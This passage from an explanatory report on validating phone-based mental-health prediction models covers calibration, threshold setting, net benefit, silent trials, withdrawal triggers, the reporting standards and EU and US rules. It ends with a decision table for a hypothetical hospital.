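| Cases in Shanghai | 148 (10.1%) | 79 (5.4%) |
| AUROC at the first university, in cross-validation | 0.773 | 0.796 |
| AUROC in Shanghai | 0.813 | 0.809 |
| Calibration intercept and slope in Shanghai | −0.668 and 1.401 | −1.227 and 1.102 |
| Brier score of the model | 0.090 | 0.063 |
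| Brier score if every student gets the average risk | 0.091 | 0.051 |
| Share of alarms that were right | 22% | 17% |

The last row is calculated from the published sensitivity and specificity. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a case, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. Despite an AUROC of 0.81, the anxiety model's predicted risks were less accurate than giving every student the average risk. If the intercept and slope were fitted together, as is usual, a predicted depression risk of 23% in Shanghai corresponded to an actual risk of about 8%.

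Mao and colleagues suggest that differences between the student populations may partly explain the poor calibration. But the predicted risks were already too high at the first university, where the intercepts were −0.891 and −0.961. A team can often correct this by putting the local intercept and slope into the equation above. The team then has to test the recalibrated model on local people whose data the team did not use to estimate the intercept and slope.

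### Setting the alarm threshold

The threshold should depend on what mistakes cost. If a missed case does harm M and a false alarm does harm F, flagging someone with risk r is worthwhile when r × M is greater than (1 − r) × F. The threshold is therefore

t = F / (F + M).

If missing a highly stressed nurse is four times as bad as calling one who is fine, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.20. Riley and colleagues advise settling thresholds with clinical experts and patient groups. At the hospital, these would be occupational health and the night staff, who can judge how it feels to get an unwanted call. They should agree on the threshold before seeing the test results.

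Net benefit then shows whether the alarms are worth having:

net benefit = [true alarms − false alarms × t / (1 − t)] / number of people.

The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 people for the model when its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.80. For simplicity, every row uses the same set of alarms. Flagging no one has a net benefit of 0.

| One missed case is as bad as | Threshold | Model, 40% stressed | Flag everyone, 40% stressed | Model, 10% stressed | Flag everyone, 10% stressed |
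|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 false alarms | 0.10 | 307 | 333 | 60 | 0 |
| 4 false alarms | 0.20 | 290 | 250 | 35 | −125 |
| 2 false alarms | 0.33 | 260 | 100 | −10 | −350 |

In exam season, the counselling service would do better to contact every student than to use the model if missed cases are very harmful. The hospital would do better not to use the model for its night staff if a missed case is only twice as bad as a false alarm.

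In the Shanghai study, the depression model's net benefit depends heavily on this judgement. Its threshold of 0.226 implies that a missed case is about 3.4 times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, the model's net benefit is about −2 per 1,000 students, about the same as flagging no one. The anxiety model has a net benefit of −22 per 1,000 at its own threshold. However, Mao and colleagues chose the thresholds to balance sensitivity and specificity, not to reflect how bad each kind of error is. If a missed case of depression is as bad as nine false alarms, the same alarms have a net benefit of 49 per 1,000, compared with 1 for flagging everyone.

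Evaluators should also compare the model with asking people how they are. Mao and colleagues' model needs answers on a wide range of habits and feelings to predict the result of a nine-question form, so a university could just use the form. A model that uses phone data and requires no answers is easier to justify, but it still has to work better than sending everyone the PHQ-4.

Finally, evaluators repeat these calculations for the subgroups they chose in advance.

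### How different Shanghai really was

The Shanghai test used students from a different university and city. Depression was about equally common in the two samples (9.3% and 10.1%), and students in both attended Chinese universities and answered the same symptom questionnaires. The samples differed in age and several behaviours, and the Shanghai sample included no sports students, who made up 7% of the first sample. A test in the opposite direction also gave good AUROCs, 0.760 for depression and 0.823 for anxiety.

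This is good evidence that the ranking carries over to another Chinese university. It doesn't show whether the ranking would hold in a different period, because the researchers could not determine when the Shanghai students took part. They also don't know how many students were invited at either university, so the students most in need of help may be missing from both samples.

A more serious weakness of the test, for anyone hoping to do the same with phones, is that students reported their habits and their symptoms in the same survey, and someone in a low mood may give gloomier answers to both. Mao and colleagues list this as a limitation. The effect would appear at any university, so external validation can't expose it. It may partly explain why this model did so much better on new students than most phone models, whose inputs don't depend on how people describe themselves.

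### Running the model in silence

In a silent trial, the finished model runs on live data in the place where it will be used, but nobody sees or acts on its output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how the use of chest X-ray software in the UK's National Health Service began with a silent trial. The radiologists could not see the software's findings, and the results helped the team choose the software's settings and prepare the safety documents.

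A silent trial can reveal problems that don't show up in a tidy research dataset. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends checking whether data arrive, how much is missing, how long predictions take, and how often the model is applied to people it was not built for. At the hospital, those people include anyone whose phone is in a locker. The trial also shows how much work the alarms would create. If the model flags 260 of 1,000 staff and occupational health can make 50 calls a week, calling everyone flagged once takes more than five weeks.

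Hiding the model's output during the trial also prevents people from acting on alarms and changing the labels. A helpful call after an alarm can lower a nurse's stress before the next rating and make a correct alarm look false. Only the model's output should stay hidden, though. If the trial uses the PHQ-9, which asks about suicidal thoughts, someone has to read the answers and respond.

Many published silent trials don't describe the most important check, which is comparing the model's outputs with what was true in the clinic where it was tested. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues, 2026) found 75 such trials from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported measures such as AUROC, but far fewer described this check. For a stress model, it means asking staff throughout the trial how they feel. The review found no formal guidelines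 for silent trials. The CANAIRI project is drafting some, and its leader told the trade magazine mivision that silent trials should become mandatory.

A silent trial can't show whether the alarms help anyone. *High Time for Pathology AI* makes this point about pathologists' workload and decisions, which can't change while the output is hidden. The hospital would need a further study that randomly assigns flagged staff to get either a call or the usual support.

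### Monitoring, and when to withdraw the model

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of clinical AI in use, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models. A team therefore has to set its own criteria for withdrawing the model, preferably before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to defend it.

The triggers below are for the invented hospital, where 31% of alarms were correct in the silent trial. Even if that rate holds, the number of correct alarms in the next 100 would usually vary by chance between 22 and 40. Staff rate their stress before anyone calls them, so the calls don't affect the labels.

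| What the hospital checks | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with too little data for a score, weekly | Twice the share in the silent trial | Withhold scores from the affected phones |
| Every 100 alarms | Fewer than 22 are right | Stop the calls until the cause is known |
| A random 200 unflagged staff, every quarter | More than 10 are highly stressed | Stop relying on the model to find people |
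| Observed cases divided by predicted cases, every 100 cases | Below 0.83 or above 1.20 | Recalibrate and test on other staff |
| A new phone system, model version or staff group | Any such change | Return to silent running |
| Managers see scores or use them to plan shifts | One occurrence | Withdraw the model |

The third row catches a drop in sensitivity, which can't be detected from the alarms alone. If sensitivity fell from 0.80 to 0.40, the number of highly stressed people among 200 unflagged staff would rise from about 5 to about 15. A team that checks often will sometimes hit a trigger by chance, so the usual first response should be to pause the model and investigate.

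### What the reporting standards require

Two international standards cover most of these points, although neither sets a pass mark. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, list 27 items that a paper on a prediction model should report. Researchers have to:

- describe the target population and the intended use
- explain how representative the data are
- justify the sample size separately for development and evaluation
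- identify differences between the two datasets, including the distribution of important predictors
- give performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups.

The checklist also includes the dates of data collection, which Mao and colleagues could not give for Shanghai. The checklist covers only reporting, so a paper can satisfy it and still describe a poor model.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is the tool for judging a model's quality. It has 16 questions about how the model was developed and 18 about how it was evaluated. They cover how representative the participants were, sample size, leakage, calibration and net benefit. One is whether a team that balanced the classes during training then recalibrated the model, since balancing makes a rare condition look common. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data* has already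 applied the tool to models that use phone and wearable data.

The separate applicability rating is the most useful part for the hospital, because the assessor judges whether the participants, inputs and outcome match the intended use. A carefully built student model could have a low risk of bias and still raise high concern about applicability to night staff.

### What EU and US rules say

In the EU, an employer may be barred from using a stress model however well it performs. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the exception is narrow. It does not cover general monitoring of stress at work or systems for detecting burnout or depression in employees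 or students. The medical exception is meant for approved medical devices.

The guidelines limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The ban would probably cover a wristband that infers stress from heart rate, but it is less clear whether location and screen unlocks count as biometric data. Even in a silent trial, the model infers how real employees feel, so a hospital in the EU needs legal advice before starting one.

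The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left this ban in place but postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which include emotion recognition where it is still allowed. Those rules require training and test data to be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on, and to take account of the place and setting. Data from sixty students would hardly meet that standard for a model used on night nurses.

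The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives the rules' new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law sets no minimum sample size, and most of the technical standards meant to supply the detail were still unfinished in October 2026.

The United States has no general federal ban on inferring emotions at work or in education. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if the developer claims it can diagnose depression, but not if it only encourages a healthy lifestyle with no link to a disease. An American company could therefore sell a "stress tracker" trained on students to employers without first showing the FDA that it works for their staff. A silent trial may also raise the question of classification, since *A practical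 guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* notes that ethics boards must decide whether a silently run system is a medical device. In 2021, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding principles that call for data representative of the intended patients. The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts medical examinations of employees, which could affect some workplace uses.

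### Whether local validation asks too much

Strict requirements can also keep useful tools from people. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes mostly just gave more time. This objection is serious for small institutions. A college with 800 students, 10% of them depressed, could not find 100 cases even if every student took part. A rule requiring full validation at every site would prevent the college from using even an excellent model.

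Collins and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever "validated". Moons and colleagues add that a model is developed once but should ideally be evaluated several times. Populations, phones and habits change, so a good result from Shanghai in one year doesn't show that the model will work at another university, or in Shanghai five years later. But if no validation is final, demanding complete proof from each site before anyone may use the model also makes little sense.

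A reasonable compromise is to require more evidence when the stakes are higher or the new site is more different. Several similar colleges could share one validation, after which each would run the model without acting on its output and check the first 100 alarms. The hospital is too different from a campus to rely on a campus result. An app that shows a score only to its user needs less evidence than one that prompts a call from occupational health, although a misleading score can still do harm. The objection has little force for current phone-based stress models. Most rank new people only slightly better than chance, so requiring validation keeps few working tools out of use.

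### The decision table

Where several rows apply, the strictest one decides.

| Finding | What it permits | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| The law bans the intended use | Research that the law allows | Deployment, whatever the scores |
| The only test split the data by record | A new test, split by person | Any claim about new people |
| The AUROC interval for new people includes 0.5 | Further research | Scores for individuals |
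| The model does no better than site, calendar, missing data or a person's own average | Using the simpler baseline, if it helps | Collecting sensor data for this purpose |
| The ranking holds up but the predicted risks are wrong | Recalibration, then a test on other local people | Showing percentages or keeping the old threshold |
| The local test has fewer than 100 cases | A silent trial, or pooling with similar sites | Calling the model locally validated |
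| Net benefit is no higher than for flagging everyone, flagging no one or asking people directly | Whichever of these is best | Alarms from the model |
| A subgroup has poor results or is too small to test | Use in the groups with good results, if the app enforces the limit | Scores for that subgroup |
| The model passes local validation and a silent trial | A limited live study with volunteers, in which a person decides whom to call | Decisions about shifts, pay or discipline, and use at a different kind of site |
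| The live study shows that the calls help | Routine use for the tested purpose, with monitoring | Use for any other purpose without a new test |
| A monitoring trigger is met | Silent running while the team investigates | Acting on alarms until the model passes again |
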